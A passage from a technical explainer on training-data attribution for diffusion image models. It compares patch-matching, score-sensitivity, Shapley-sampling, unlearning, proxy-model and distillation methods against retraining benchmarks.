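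NDA can also show which part of a training image matched which part of the query. Zhao and colleagues present examples in which the highlighted patches look alike, but NDA selects patches by their similarity, so the examples are not evidence of influence. Testing whether the patches influenced the output would require retraining with only those regions altered.

NDA assigns nearly the same total credit for every query because the matching weights for each patch of the query add up to 1. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the total is at most 1,024, whether the query is a near-copy of a training image, a picture unlike anything in the training set, or a photograph that no model generated. The scores therefore divide credit among training images without showing whether any of them influenced the query. In the summary of the 2026 conference version, Zhao and colleagues call them "estimates of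 influence rather than proof of data use".

The total also depends on having the full training set. If an artist ran NDA with only her own paintings as the training data, it would divide all the credit among them. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, since each score involves only one training image. To get meaningful NDA scores, the artist would need the rest of the training data, which the owner of a commercial model may not disclose.

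### Comparing billions of patches

Comparing every patch of the query with every patch in the training set takes a lot of memory if we cut out and store all the patches first. Neighbouring patches overlap, so we would store each pixel many times. With 21×21 patches, the CIFAR-10 training set would grow 441-fold, from about 0.6 gigabytes to 270, at four bytes per number.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by expanding the squared distance:

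‖x − √aₜ · u‖² = ‖x‖² − 2√aₜ · ⟨x, u⟩ + aₜ · ‖u‖².

The first and last terms are sums of squares within single patches. The middle term is the inner product of the query's patch x with the training patch u. Sliding x across a training image and taking the inner product at each position is a convolution, which graphics processors compute quickly without storing the patches separately. Here x takes the place of the learned filter in a convolutional network.

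Storing the results for one query patch requires one number per training pixel position, or about 0.2 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Processing 100 query patches together takes about 20 gigabytes. Memory use depends on the number and size of the training images and the number of query patches in a batch, but no longer on patch size.

Patch matching still requires a lot of arithmetic. One CIFAR-10 query takes about 52 billion patch comparisons at each noise step, not counting those at half resolution. The number grows in proportion to the size of the training set and the fourth power of image width. With 512×512 images, a query would need about 65,000 times as many comparisons per training image, even if the patches stayed small. Almost all of this work depends on the query, so it must be repeated for each new one.

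### How well do the scores predict retraining?

Zhao and colleagues tested NDA with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The table compares NDA with the better of their two CLIP baselines and with D-TRAK. The scores are multiplied by 100 and listed first for real held-out images, then for generated images.

| Method | CIFAR-2, real / generated | CIFAR-10, real / generated | CelebA, real / generated |
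|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine | 8.54 / 4.01 | 3.39 / 1.69 | 10.92 / 3.03 |
| NDA | 24.88 / 15.91 | 11.81 / 7.41 | 16.89 / 13.92 |
| D-TRAK | 26.79 / 18.82 | 14.69 / 11.05 | 22.83 / 16.84 |

On generated images, NDA's LDS is about four times CLIP's or more on all three datasets. It is roughly two to three times that of TRAK, which uses the model's gradients. NDA achieves this without using the generator, which shows that the poor results of CLIP and plain pixels came partly from how they compared images.

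NDA still trails D-TRAK everywhere. On generated images it reaches 85% of D-TRAK's score on CIFAR-2 and 83% on CelebA, but only 67% on CIFAR-10. The first two training sets have 5,000 images each and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the gap may widen as datasets grow, although three datasets are too few to tell. DAS, another gradient method, beat D-TRAK in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues originally described NDA as closely matching gradient-based approaches. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the safer claim that NDA is the best of the methods they tested that use neither the model's parameters nor its gradients.

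NDA does better on the removal test. For each of 60 generated images, Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained the model and regenerated the image from the same random seed. The median pixel distance from the original was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP on CIFAR-2, and 14.38, 13.18 and 10.30 on CelebA.

When the images were compared using CLIP embeddings instead, D-TRAK came out slightly ahead. The similarity between original and regenerated images was 0.91 on CIFAR-2 and 0.93 on CelebA for D-TRAK, against 0.92 and 0.94 for NDA, and lower similarity means a larger change. NDA compares pixels, so it probably selects images that affect colour and texture in particular places, which a pixel distance would detect better than CLIP would. The test is therefore evidence that NDA finds influential images, but it doesn't establish that NDA finds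 them better than D-TRAK.

The removals were also large, at a fifth of the training set, and CIFAR-2 contains only cars and horses. In one example, the model still generated a car after random removal or removal by CLIP, but generated a mixture of car and horse after removal by NDA or D-TRAK. NDA must have found something beyond the right class, because CLIP is good at grouping images by subject and presumably deleted mostly cars too. Otherwise, deleting 1,000 of the roughly 2,500 cars might be expected to produce the mixture.

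### Small images, no prompts and no negative scores

All of these tests used images of 32×32 or 64×64 pixels and models that take no prompts. NDA ignores captions, so for a text-to-image model it would give the same score to two training images with identical pixels but different captions, whatever the prompt was. Many large generators also remove noise from a compressed representation of the image, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether matching pixel patches works for them.

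NDA scores cannot be negative, since each is a sum of exponentials divided by other exponentials. An influence function gives opposite signs to training images that help the model fit the query and those that make the fit worse. The lowest score NDA can give a harmful image is near zero, about the same as for an image with no effect. Zhao and colleagues display some low-scoring images as "opponents", which they define as examples with negative influence scores, but under NDA these can only be the images that match the query least. Training on an unusual car might make the model fit an ordinary car worse, yet NDA would give the unusual car a positive score for the patches they share.

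Tuning is a more practical problem. Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes, the balance between resolutions, the number of patches to keep and the range of noise steps based on LDS on real held-out images. NDA trains no models, but choosing its settings relied on 192 retrained models per dataset. The table's results for real images are therefore somewhat flattering. The results for generated images are fairer because Zhao and colleagues kept the same settings, though the evaluation also used the same retrained models.

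Someone with a new dataset would have to borrow settings, and it isn't obvious which ones. At steps 400 and 500, the best patches were 21 pixels wide on CIFAR-2 but 11 or 13 on CelebA, whose images are twice as wide. D-TRAK has a similar weakness, since its results depend heavily on a damping constant that researchers also choose by retraining.

The data might supply better settings. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks learn to rely on particular neighbourhoods because of correlations between pixels in the training images, not because of convolution. They found similar neighbourhoods in the best linear denoiser, which requires no network. According to a survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), these neighbourhoods are local for natural images but spread across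 the picture for aligned faces. Square patches that can match at any position may therefore work poorly for the faces in CelebA. Kamb and Ganguli found that their U-Net for CelebA behaved more like the denoiser that matches patches only at the same position in each image, probably because eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every photograph.

Deriving the patch shapes from pixel correlations would make NDA less dependent on retraining, but the gain in accuracy might be modest. In Niedoba and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a denoiser with such shapes had an r² of 0.69, against 0.66 for square patches with translation symmetry. Letting the importance of each pixel vary smoothly gave a larger improvement, but they fitted those importances to a trained network's outputs, so an attribution method that did the same would no longer use only the data.

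### Attribution without a model

NDA gives every model the same scores, which Zhao and colleagues defend by saying that the scores stay consistent across architectures and training regimes. Their reported experiments don't show this, because they used one U-Net per dataset, with the same basic design and training procedure throughout. And since NDA never uses the model, its scores for a given image would be consistent across architectures even if they were wrong. The relevant test would be to retrain several kinds of model on the same random subsets and check whether NDA predicts all of their losses equally well.

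Other research supports the defence more than their own experiments do. Zhang and colleagues found agreement between diffusion models, which hints at a shared pattern of influence. This agreement held across transformers and U-Nets, across different training losses, and even for models trained to imitate another diffusion model.

But the agreement has limits. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA photographs and generated images from the same noise with each. The standard version, with three stages that reduce the image's resolution, generated new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a fourth stage made the model mostly copy training images, and removing one of the original three made the faces badly distorted. Using fewer channels blurred the faces.

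NDA's results would reflect some of these differences, because each model's output is a different query. But if two models generate the same image, NDA returns the same list for both. A model that copies one photograph may depend almost entirely on it, while a model that generalises may depend a little on hundreds. Levine and Weiss used a very small training set, where differences in architecture probably matter more than usual, but NDA's best results also come from fairly small training sets.

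Even where models agree, their shared behaviour may not come from matching particular training patches. Niedoba and colleagues added generated images to the pool of images their patch-based denoiser draws patches from. This raised its r² against a trained network from 0.73 to 0.76, although the network was not trained on the added images. The denoiser apparently predicts networks better when it has a fuller sample of what images look like in general. When patch matching is used for attribution, some of the best-matching patches can therefore belong to images that had no influence.

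Relying on agreement between models has a more basic problem. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on subsets of a dataset that had no images in common. With enough training images, the two learned nearly the same score function. Suppose both then generate almost the same picture from the same noise. NDA would divide all the credit among images from whichever subset it was given, even though swapping one subset for the other would hardly have changed the picture. This agreement between models is the best evidence for ignoring the model, but it also suggests that, with enough data, the picture did not depend on any of the images that NDA ranks highest.

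## What can be learned by querying a trained model?

Running the trained model takes far less compute than retraining and can reveal differences between models that patch matching misses. How much it reveals depends on what the model returns. A commercial image service returns only finished images. Someone with access to the score function can submit any noisy image at any noise level and get the network's noise prediction, which gives much more information.

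### A derivative of the score

Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, use the score function to forecast how a diffusion model would change if its training data changed slightly. Let ρ be the distribution of the training data and ν the distribution of some images of interest, such as one artist's paintings. Now mix the two, giving ν a small share η:

(1 − η) · ρ + η · ν.

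Adding noise to this mixture produces the same mixture of the two noisy densities, ρₜ and νₜ. The score is the gradient of the log density, so at any noisy image the mixture's score is

score(η) = [(1 − η) · ρₜ · s_ρ + η · νₜ · s_ν] / [(1 − η) · ρₜ + η · νₜ],

where s_ρ and s_ν are the scores of the two distributions on their own. Differentiating this with the quotient rule and setting η to 0 cancels most of the terms and leaves

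d score / dη = (νₜ / ρₜ) · (s_ν − s_ρ).

The difference between the scores gives the direction of the change, which runs from where the model already pushes the noisy image to where the images of interest would push it. The density ratio makes the change small if the noisy image is unlikely to have come from those images.

When ν is a single training image and the model has the ideal score, the density ratio is N times the matching weight from patch matching, computed on whole images. The formula multiplies that weight by the difference between the image's pull and the model's overall direction. An image that pulls the same way as the rest of the data therefore has little effect, even if its matching weight is high.

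None of this requires weight gradients or the full training set. The network supplies s_ρ, and the ideal score formula supplies νₜ and s_ν from the images of interest alone. The density ρₜ takes the most work. Scarvelis and Solomon calculate it by adding up how much the model spreads out or squeezes together nearby points along the sampling path, which requires derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input.

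### Small changes and large removals

For the earlier training set of −1 and +1, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the score at a noisy value of 0.5 is −0.038. If +1 were the only training example, the score would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The exponentials for −1 and +1 are 0.325 and 0.882, so the density ratio for +1 is 0.882 divided by their average, or 1.462. The derivative is 1.462 × (0.5 + 0.038), or about 0.786.

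Removing the example at +1 corresponds to η = −1, because 2ρ − ν leaves only the example at −1. The first-order forecast for the new score is therefore −0.038 − 0.786 ≈ −0.82, while the exact score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The table compares this removal with three other changes at the same noisy value.

| Change to the training data | Noise | Forecast change in score | Exact change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
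| Shift a tenth of the weight to +1 | 1 | +0.079 | +0.075 |
| Remove +1 | 1 | −0.79 | −1.46 |
| Remove one of two copies of +1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Remove +1 | 0.5 | −0.28 | −7.86 |

The forecast is good for the small shift and for removing a duplicate, but it captures only about half of the change from removing +1 entirely. With less noise, it is almost useless. In a large dataset, the exact change from removing an example with matching weight w is the forecast multiplied by 1/(1 − w), which has the same form as the leverage correction for influence functions. The forecast is accurate when many examples share the weight but fails when one example dominates.

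When a model copies a training example, that example dominates, so the forecast is least reliable where counterfactual influence is greatest. The forecast is also unreliable when a whole group is removed and the group's combined weight is high. Trained networks that generalise probably depend less on single images than the ideal score does, which would make the forecast's errors smaller.

With the same inputs, the mixture formula can also give the exact score after a removal. Setting η to −1 in the example gives a score of −1.5. But if one image dominates, the denominator becomes a small difference between two large densities, so a slight error in either density would change the result greatly.

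### From a changed score to a changed picture

A changed score alters every step of generation, and each altered step changes the input to the next. Write the sampling process as dx/ds = v(x, s), where v is the speed and direction in which the model moves the image x at time s. Let ψ be the change in x per unit of η. It starts at zero, because both models begin with the same noise, and then follows

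dψ/ds = ∂v/∂η + J · ψ.

The first term is the direct effect of the changed score at the current step. The second term accounts for the change accumulated so far. The altered image is in a slightly different place, so the model moves it differently, and J, the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to x, describes this difference. At the end of sampling, the forecast image is the original plus η · ψ. The same equation works for samplers that add fresh noise at each step, provided both models receive the same noise.

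These derivatives are with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Software can compute the product J · ψ without building the matrix, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as generating an image and measuring its likelihood along the way. Scarvelis and Solomon call this black-box access, but an ordinary image service would not be enough because it does not return scores.

To test the forecasts, the researchers trained a model on 10,000 CelebA photographs. They chose 495 more that CLIP matched to the phrase "a photo of an old man" and trained a second model from scratch on both sets, giving the new photographs a tenth of the total weight. Both models generated images from the same noise, and the researchers correlated the forecast change in each image with the actual change. They ran a similar test with handwritten digits, adding printed characters in many fonts. In another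 pair of tests, they fine-tuned the original model on only the new images.

The baseline was optimal transport, which pairs generated images with images from the new training data so that the total distance between pairs is small. It then predicts that each generated image will move towards its paired image. The table gives median correlations.

| Test | Sensitivity formula | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
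| Faces, retraining | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Digits, retraining | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Faces, fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Digits, fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.46 means the forecast, suitably rescaled, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the actual change. Some of the rest comes from the randomness of retraining, which no method could forecast. Fine-tuning avoids much of that randomness by starting from the same weights. The baseline improved too, which suggests that fine-tuning probably also produces a simpler change.

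We can learn less about the density ratio from the results. Scarvelis and Solomon limited it to between 0.1 and 10 for numerical stability. Density ratios for images with thousands of pixels tend to be extreme, so most values were probably at one of the limits. If so, the tests mainly measured whether the difference between scores points in the right direction, not whether the ratio can separate relevant images from irrelevant ones.

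The image tests also added groups of images but never removed any, and correlation does not measure the size of the change. The tests show that the formula can roughly predict how new data would change a picture. Ranking 50,000 training images with it would require a separate prediction for each one, and nobody has yet compared such a ranking with retraining.

### Sampling in place of retraining

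Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, use only finished images, but they value whole contributors across everything a model generates and do not attribute individual images. Shapley values require the quality of a model trained on each of many subsets of contributors. SurrogateSHAP estimates that quality without training any of those models:

1. Choose a random subset of contributors.
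2. Give the existing model only the prompts associated with those contributors, in proportion to their share of the training data.
3. Measure the property of interest, such as average aesthetic quality, on the resulting images.
4. Repeat for several hundred subsets.
5. Fit a set of decision trees that predicts the measurement from which contributors were in the subset.
6. Calculate Shapley values from the trees, using an algorithm that is exact for this type of model.

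For example, to imitate a model trained on only two painters, Lu and colleagues prompt the full model for paintings "by" each of the two and ignore the other 256 artists in the dataset. This works if the smaller model would have produced much the same images for those two names. They prove that the error in the measurement is at most L · ε, where ε limits how far the two models' images differ for the same prompt and noise, and L is how quickly the measurement changes with such differences.

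The decision trees help when contributors' effects interact. In an artificial game with ten players and strong interactions, the trees had an error of 0.010 after 512 subsets, compared with 0.085 for the weighted least squares that Lin and colleagues used for their Shapley values. When the effects just added up, least squares was almost exact and the trees were worse.

Lu and colleagues tested SurrogateSHAP on three tasks:

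- **Object classes:** They trained a small model on 10,000 images from 20 classes and treated each class as a contributor. They measured image quality with FID, which compares generated and real images, and with the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images.
- **Painters:** They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 5,000 Post-Impressionist works by 258 artists and measured the average score from an automatic judge of aesthetic quality.
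- **Fashion brands:** They fine-tuned FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, on 4,468 product photographs from 100 brands. They measured the diversity of its images and, using LPIPS, their perceptual distance from the training photographs.

They checked the central assumption by training models on 100 subsets for each task. The table shows the rank correlation between the sampled and trained measurements, then the linear datamodeling score (LDS, multiplied by 100) on separate subsets, each with half of the contributors. The LDS columns compare SurrogateSHAP with leave-one-out retraining and with Lin and colleagues' earlier method, which fine-tunes a slimmed-down model for every subset.

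| Measurement | Sampled vs trained | LDS, SurrogateSHAP | LDS, fine-tuned subsets | LDS, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes, FID | 0.98 | 51.2 | −14.1 | 34.8 |
| Object classes, Inception Score | 0.94 | 79.7 | 40.0 | 48.3 |
| Painters, aesthetic score | 0.59 | 39.0 | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| Brands, diversity | 0.50 | 32.4 | 20.3 | −3.9 |
| Brands, LPIPS | 0.44 | 42.6 | 18.6 | −1.5 |

Sampling imitated the effect of missing data very well for the object classes but only moderately for painters and brands. The near-perfect correlations for the classes probably overstate how good the imitation was. The 100 subsets varied widely in size, and a model limited to a few classes will do badly on FID and the Inception Score whether the limit comes from training or from the prompts. The LDS is a harder test because its subsets are all the same size, and SurrogateSHAP still had the highest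 score on every measurement. None of the similarity or gradient methods in the comparison scored above 28, but most of them were designed to attribute single images.

The approach misses some of an artist's influence, which matters for payment. If the measurement is an average, such as the mean aesthetic score, the value of a subset is the weighted average of the scores for each artist's own prompts. An artist therefore gets credit only for images that the model generates under that artist's name. If one painter's work taught the model a use of colour that improves pictures "by" everyone else, retraining without that painter could detect the effect, but sampling cannot.

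Sampling took about 11 minutes per subset for object classes, compared with 234 for retraining. For painters it took 11 minutes instead of 129, and for brands 35 instead of 105. The total time is still large because the method needs many subsets. Sampling for the 600 object-class subsets one after another would take about 107 hours, and for the 800 brand subsets about 470 hours.

Lu and colleagues also retrained the model without the top-ranked contributors. Removing the top 10% of classes worsened FID by 32%, compared with about 17% when the removed classes were those ranked highest by leave-one-out or CLIP. The results for brands were less consistent. Diversity fell by 16% without the top 5% of brands but by 0.6% without the top 20%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across seeds.

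The most practical test used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on skin photographs from ten hospitals. In its generated images, signs of melanoma were correlated with apparent sex (0.21), when the correlation should have been close to zero. SurrogateSHAP identified one hospital as the main source, and many of that hospital's photographs contained dark body hair. Retraining without that hospital's photographs reduced the correlation to 0.0005. Removing the hospital whose labels had the strongest link between sex and melanoma reduced it only to 0.11, so inspecting the labels would have led to the wrong hospital.

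SurrogateSHAP requires each contributor to have separate prompts, such as an artist's name or a brand. It could not divide credit for "a watercolour of a cat" among thousands of unnamed photographers. It also values contributors by a property of many images, so it cannot be used to determine whether one disputed picture depended on an artist's work.

### Fine-tuning a group away

GUDA, from Murata and colleagues, can attribute a single image to groups of training examples, but it has to change the model's weights, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model to forget each group.

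For models without prompts, the fine-tuning uses the ideal score formula. GUDA adds noise to an image from the unwanted group, finds the remaining training images most likely to have produced the noisy result, and trains the network to denoise towards their weighted average. In the two-point example, the original model's estimate of the clean value was 0.462. To remove +1, GUDA would train the network to predict −1 instead, which gives the exact score of −1.5 without using the first-order forecast. A second loss keeps the network's predictions for the remaining images close to the original ones.

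Text-to-image models need a different target, because a prompt that describes a removed style has no matching images left. GUDA replaces the style words in the prompt with those of a similar style that remains. It then trains the network to match, when given the original prompt, the unaltered model's output for the new one.

Murata and colleagues tested whether GUDA identified the same group as most influential as retraining without each group did. One test used 2,048 generated CIFAR-10 images, with the ten object classes as groups. The other used 320 images from Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, with 16 of the styles as candidates. The DAS scores average the image scores within each class, and the AbU scores sum them within each style.

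| Method | CIFAR-10, same top class | Time | Styles, same top style | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min | 45.6% | 8 h 54 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | Under 1 min | 33.8% | Under 1 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min | | |
| AbU | | | 4.7% | 158 h 33 min |
| Retraining | Reference | 207 h 47 min | Reference | 46 h 8 min |

GUDA's lead over DAS on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, but GUDA took about a seventeenth of the time. GUDA's advantage over CLIP is clearer for styles, where the most similar group is less often the most influential. AbU did no better than chance, though the researchers scored only 20 training images per style to save time.

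GUDA is better at finding the top group than at ordering the rest. Its rank correlation with retraining across all groups was only 0.27 for the classes and 0.24 for the styles. Because it removes one group at a time, it may give little credit to either of two near-duplicate groups, such as the twinned cartoon characters. For the styles, even the reference models started from standard Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a great deal of art, so the test measured what each style added during fine-tuning.

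### Proxy models

Outsiders usually cannot fine-tune a commercial model or query its score function. If they have the training data, they can train a proxy model and use it for attribution. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image classifier, a music generator and the language model GPT-2 in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They trained various proxies on the same data as each target and computed TRAK scores from the proxies' gradients. To see whether the scores predicted the target's behaviour, they used versions of the target trained on 50 random subsets. The method still needs the proxy's weight gradients, but it does not need the target's.

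| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 classifier | Same design | 1.00 | 32.4 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 28.4 |
| | Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 21.2 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 13.7 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 9.9 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1.00 | 45.8 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 44.8 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1.00 | 16.9 |
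| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 16.5 |
| | GPT-2 design with 3.7 million weights | 0.03 | 10.4 |

Small proxies can work well. A proxy with half of the music model's layers gave almost the same LDS as one with the full design, and a classifier with 1.5% of its target's weights kept about two-thirds of the LDS. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that the proxy should come from the same family of architectures as the target, but their results suggest that this is not enough. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9 but did worse than a plain convolutional network, and adding three layers to the music model reduced its LDS by more than a third. TRAK may work less well on some of these proxies, whatever the target is.

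Querying the target model hardly improved attribution. The researchers trained a second set of proxies both to learn from the data and to imitate the target's outputs. These proxies matched the target's predictions more closely, but their attribution scores were only about as good as the first set's. Two models can produce the same outputs but have different gradients, so imitating a commercial model through its public interface may do little to improve attribution.

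Untrained models also produced useful scores. With random weights, TRAK beat chance both at predicting the behavior of retrained models and at finding wrong labels, and averaging over several random models improved its results. For GPT-2, scores from the standard pre-trained version had an LDS of 18.2, compared with 16.1 for a version fine-tuned on the data in question. Fine-tuning on the 60% of the training data ranked highest by either version led to similar losses.

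This result is useful to anyone choosing data before an expensive training run. But if a model that has never trained on the data produces attributions as good as those from one that has, the scores cannot reflect much that is specific to the trained model. They may mostly reflect which examples that architecture represents as similar. LDS cannot settle this, because it measures how a type of model responds to data on average. The experiments included no diffusion models, so they do not show that a small open image generator could stand in for a commercial one.

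### When the training data is missing too

All the proxies were trained on the target's full training set, but outsiders often have neither that set nor the target's weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume access to the data because attribution means comparing training examples, and they argue that missing data undermines the task more than a missing model does. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. An artist might learn from a summary that a model was trained on a certain website, but the summary would not include the images.

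Data-only methods also fail in this situation, even though they don't use the model, because an artist cannot tell whether thousands of other training images resemble the generated image more than her own paintings do. SurrogateSHAP needs less data, but it still requires a list of contributors, their prompts and their shares of the training set.

The sensitivity formula comes closest to working without the training data, since it requires only the artist's own images and access to the score function. But it predicts what would happen if those images had more weight, and it gives a prediction whether or not the model trained on them. Predicting the effect of removing them makes sense only if they were in the training set, and the size of the effect depends on their share of that set. Determining whether the model trained on them is a separate problem, called membership inference.

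## Can a slow attribution method be distilled into a fast one?

A company that owns a generator usually has its weights and training data, so its main obstacle is computation. AbU+, the improved unlearning method, takes about two hours to attribute one image to a training set of about 100,000. Distillation does this computation, including the weight gradients, in advance for a few thousand example queries, then uses the results to train a fast model. Researchers call the slow method the teacher and the fast model the student.

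The student turns an image into an embedding. It is trained to place a query's embedding closest to the embeddings of the training images that the teacher ranks highest for that query.

Each new query then needs only a nearest-neighbour search, as with CLIP or DINO, but the embeddings reflect a different kind of similarity. A student can learn which resemblances count towards the teacher's influence scores.

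### Ranking 5,000 generated images in advance

Wang and colleagues distilled AbU+ in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They generated 5,000 images from MS-COCO prompts and kept 100 of them for validation. For each image, they used DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images, then used AbU+ to rank only those. This produced 50 million ranks and took 1,250 GPU-hours. Running AbU+ on the full training set for every image would have taken about 10,000.

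The shortlist could miss influential images that don't look like the query, so the researchers tested it by retraining without the images AbU+ ranked highest. Removing the top 500 raised the query's loss by 0.0058 whether AbU+ had searched the shortlist or the full training set. Removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0097 for the shortlist and 0.0107 for the full set. The shortlist therefore seems to lose little at the top of the ranking but more at lower ranks.

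The student combines a DINO embedding of the image with a CLIP embedding of its caption or prompt, and a small network maps the pair to a new embedding. Training compares two numbers for each query and candidate. The label π is the teacher's rank divided by 10,000, so it is close to 0 for the most influential candidate and 1 for the least. The student's prediction is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α · cos(q, z) + β))),

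where α and β are learned constants, and the loss is the cross-entropy, −π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p). Because low labels mean high influence, α has to be negative if similar embeddings are to indicate influence. With α = −10 and β = 5, for example, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives p = 0.018, or a rank of about 180, while a similarity of 0.2 gives a rank of about 9,500.

Training with the squared error, (p − π)², failed to converge, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this loss is unsuited to so many closely spaced ranks. The shape of the prediction function may also contribute, because under the squared error it would leave the worst mistakes almost uncorrected. If p is 0.99 when the label is 0.01, the gradient with respect to α · cos + β is 0.98 for the cross-entropy but only 0.02 for the squared error.

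Training only on shortlists creates another problem, because each shortlist covers only about a twelfth of the training set and the student must later search all of it. The researchers therefore drew a random image from outside the shortlist for 10% of the training examples and gave it the worst possible rank. This raised the student's mean average precision from 0.709 to 0.724. That measure treats the teacher's top 1,000 images as correct and equals 1 if the student ranks them all above the rest. Drawing more random images made the student less accurate, probably because it left fewer examples of the harder choices between similar candidates.

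Much of the teacher's computation may be unnecessary. Accuracy fell only slightly until the researchers used less than a fifth of each shortlist. With a fixed budget of 2.45 million ranks, ranking fewer candidates per query and including more queries worked better.

### Pictures or captions?

Before tuning, CLIP's caption embeddings matched AbU+'s rankings on MS-COCO better than image embeddings from DINO or CLIP did. After tuning, image embeddings did better than caption embeddings, and DINO and caption embeddings combined did best.

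The early lead for captions shows that a method can agree with the teacher without being good at finding influential images. When Wang and colleagues removed the 500 training images with the best-matching captions and retrained, the query's loss rose by 0.0038, barely more than the 0.0035 for random removal. Removing DINO's choices raised it by 0.0048, even though DINO agreed less with AbU+. Tuning did improve results on this kind of test, closing about half of the gap between the untuned features and AbU+ when 4,000 images were removed.

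The researchers then distilled AbU+ for Stable Diffusion, using the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M as the training set. For each query, they used CLIP to retrieve 100,000 candidates, and AbU+ ranked a random fifth of them. Producing these rankings for 5,050 training and validation queries took 15,150 GPU-hours. This time, students that used only image embeddings did much worse than those that included the captions.

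AbU+'s own results showed the same preference for text. One prompt mentioned magical owls, and AbU+ ranked pictures of owls highly even though the generated image contained none. The owl pictures may have influenced the image in some less visible way, or they may have ranked highly only because their captions matched the prompt. The way AbU+ unlearns a query may partly explain the preference, since it changes only the weights that connect the prompt to the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because AbU+ does the same on MS-COCO, where image embeddings were more useful.

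We can't tell from the Stable Diffusion test which explanation is right, because it measured only whether the student ranked the 100,000 candidates as AbU+ did, not the effect of retraining without the top-ranked images. A student could therefore get a perfect score by copying a teacher whose rankings had nothing to do with influence. The candidates were also only 0.025% of the training set, so the test didn't show how well the student would pick them out from the other 399.9 million images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify whether these attributions reflect true influence.

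### TIDE uses the generator's own activations

The student in Fast Data Attribution never runs the generator, whereas TIDE, from Liu and colleagues, builds its embeddings from the generator's activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute during a forward pass. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image and run it through the generator once.
2. Add up the activations from all 12 of the generator's main blocks.
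3. Combine the results for different parts of the image, using a learned weighting.
4. Pass the combined vector through a small network to get an embedding of 768 numbers.

Only the last two steps involve training. They have 3.2 million weights, about 3% as many as the generator, which stays unchanged.

Like its teacher TID, TIDE adds the same noise to the query and every training image. In the main tests, it did this for 32 noise draws and averaged the cosine similarities.

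TID makes a convenient teacher because one backward pass per image is enough to compare all the images in a batch with one another. A batch of 128 images gives 16,256 scores, since each image serves as a query against the other 127. One pass through CIFAR-10 produces more than 6 million scores, none of which need to be stored. The forward pass also supplies the student's activations. AbU+ would require unlearning each image in the batch separately.

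TIDE took much less computing time to prepare than AbU+'s rankings, although the two groups used different generators and hardware. Training TIDE and embedding the training set took 3.8 hours for CIFAR-10 and 10 hours for MS-COCO on one GPU. Computing AbU+'s rankings for MS-COCO took 1,250 GPU-hours.

Random batches have a disadvantage, because most of the images in them have little influence on one another. If we count the top 2% of CIFAR-10 as influential, a batch contains only two or three influential images for each query. TIDE compensates with a loss that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For each query, the loss penalises the student when it puts two candidates in the wrong order, and multiplies the penalty by

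|1/log₂(1 + r₁) − 1/log₂(1 + r₂)|,

where r₁ and r₂ are the teacher's ranks for the two candidates. The multiplier is 0.37 for ranks 1 and 2 but only 0.0003 for ranks 100 and 101, so a mistake at the top costs over a thousand times as much.

TIDE trains only on pairs of real training images but is meant to attribute generated ones. To test whether it can, Liu and colleagues compared its rankings of the full training set with TID's, using 20 generated queries in each of three runs per dataset. The Spearman correlations were 0.87 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 on ArtBench-10 and 0.86 on MS-COCO. This is close agreement, but a correlation over 50,000 images depends mostly on the order of images far from the top, so two rankings could reach 0.87 and still differ considerably in their top 1,000.

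### How a student can match its teacher

On CIFAR-10, the student, TIDE, did slightly better than its teacher, TID, in Liu and colleagues' removal test, with an average AUC of 0.858 against 0.835. The difference is smaller than TID's standard error of 0.027, so it is safer to say that TIDE matched TID. TIDE did worse on the other two datasets, with 0.850 against 0.889 on ArtBench-10 and 0.748 against 0.783 on MS-COCO.

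*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains how a student can be more accurate than the teacher it copies when the teacher's errors are partly random. Suppose 100 similar images each have a true score of 2, and the teacher's scores are too high by 0.5 on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A student that cannot tell the images apart will learn their average score, which is about 2.5 with a standard error of 0.1. This average is usually closer to the truth than a single score from the teacher, because most of the random error cancels out. The systematic error of 0.5 remains however many examples the student sees.

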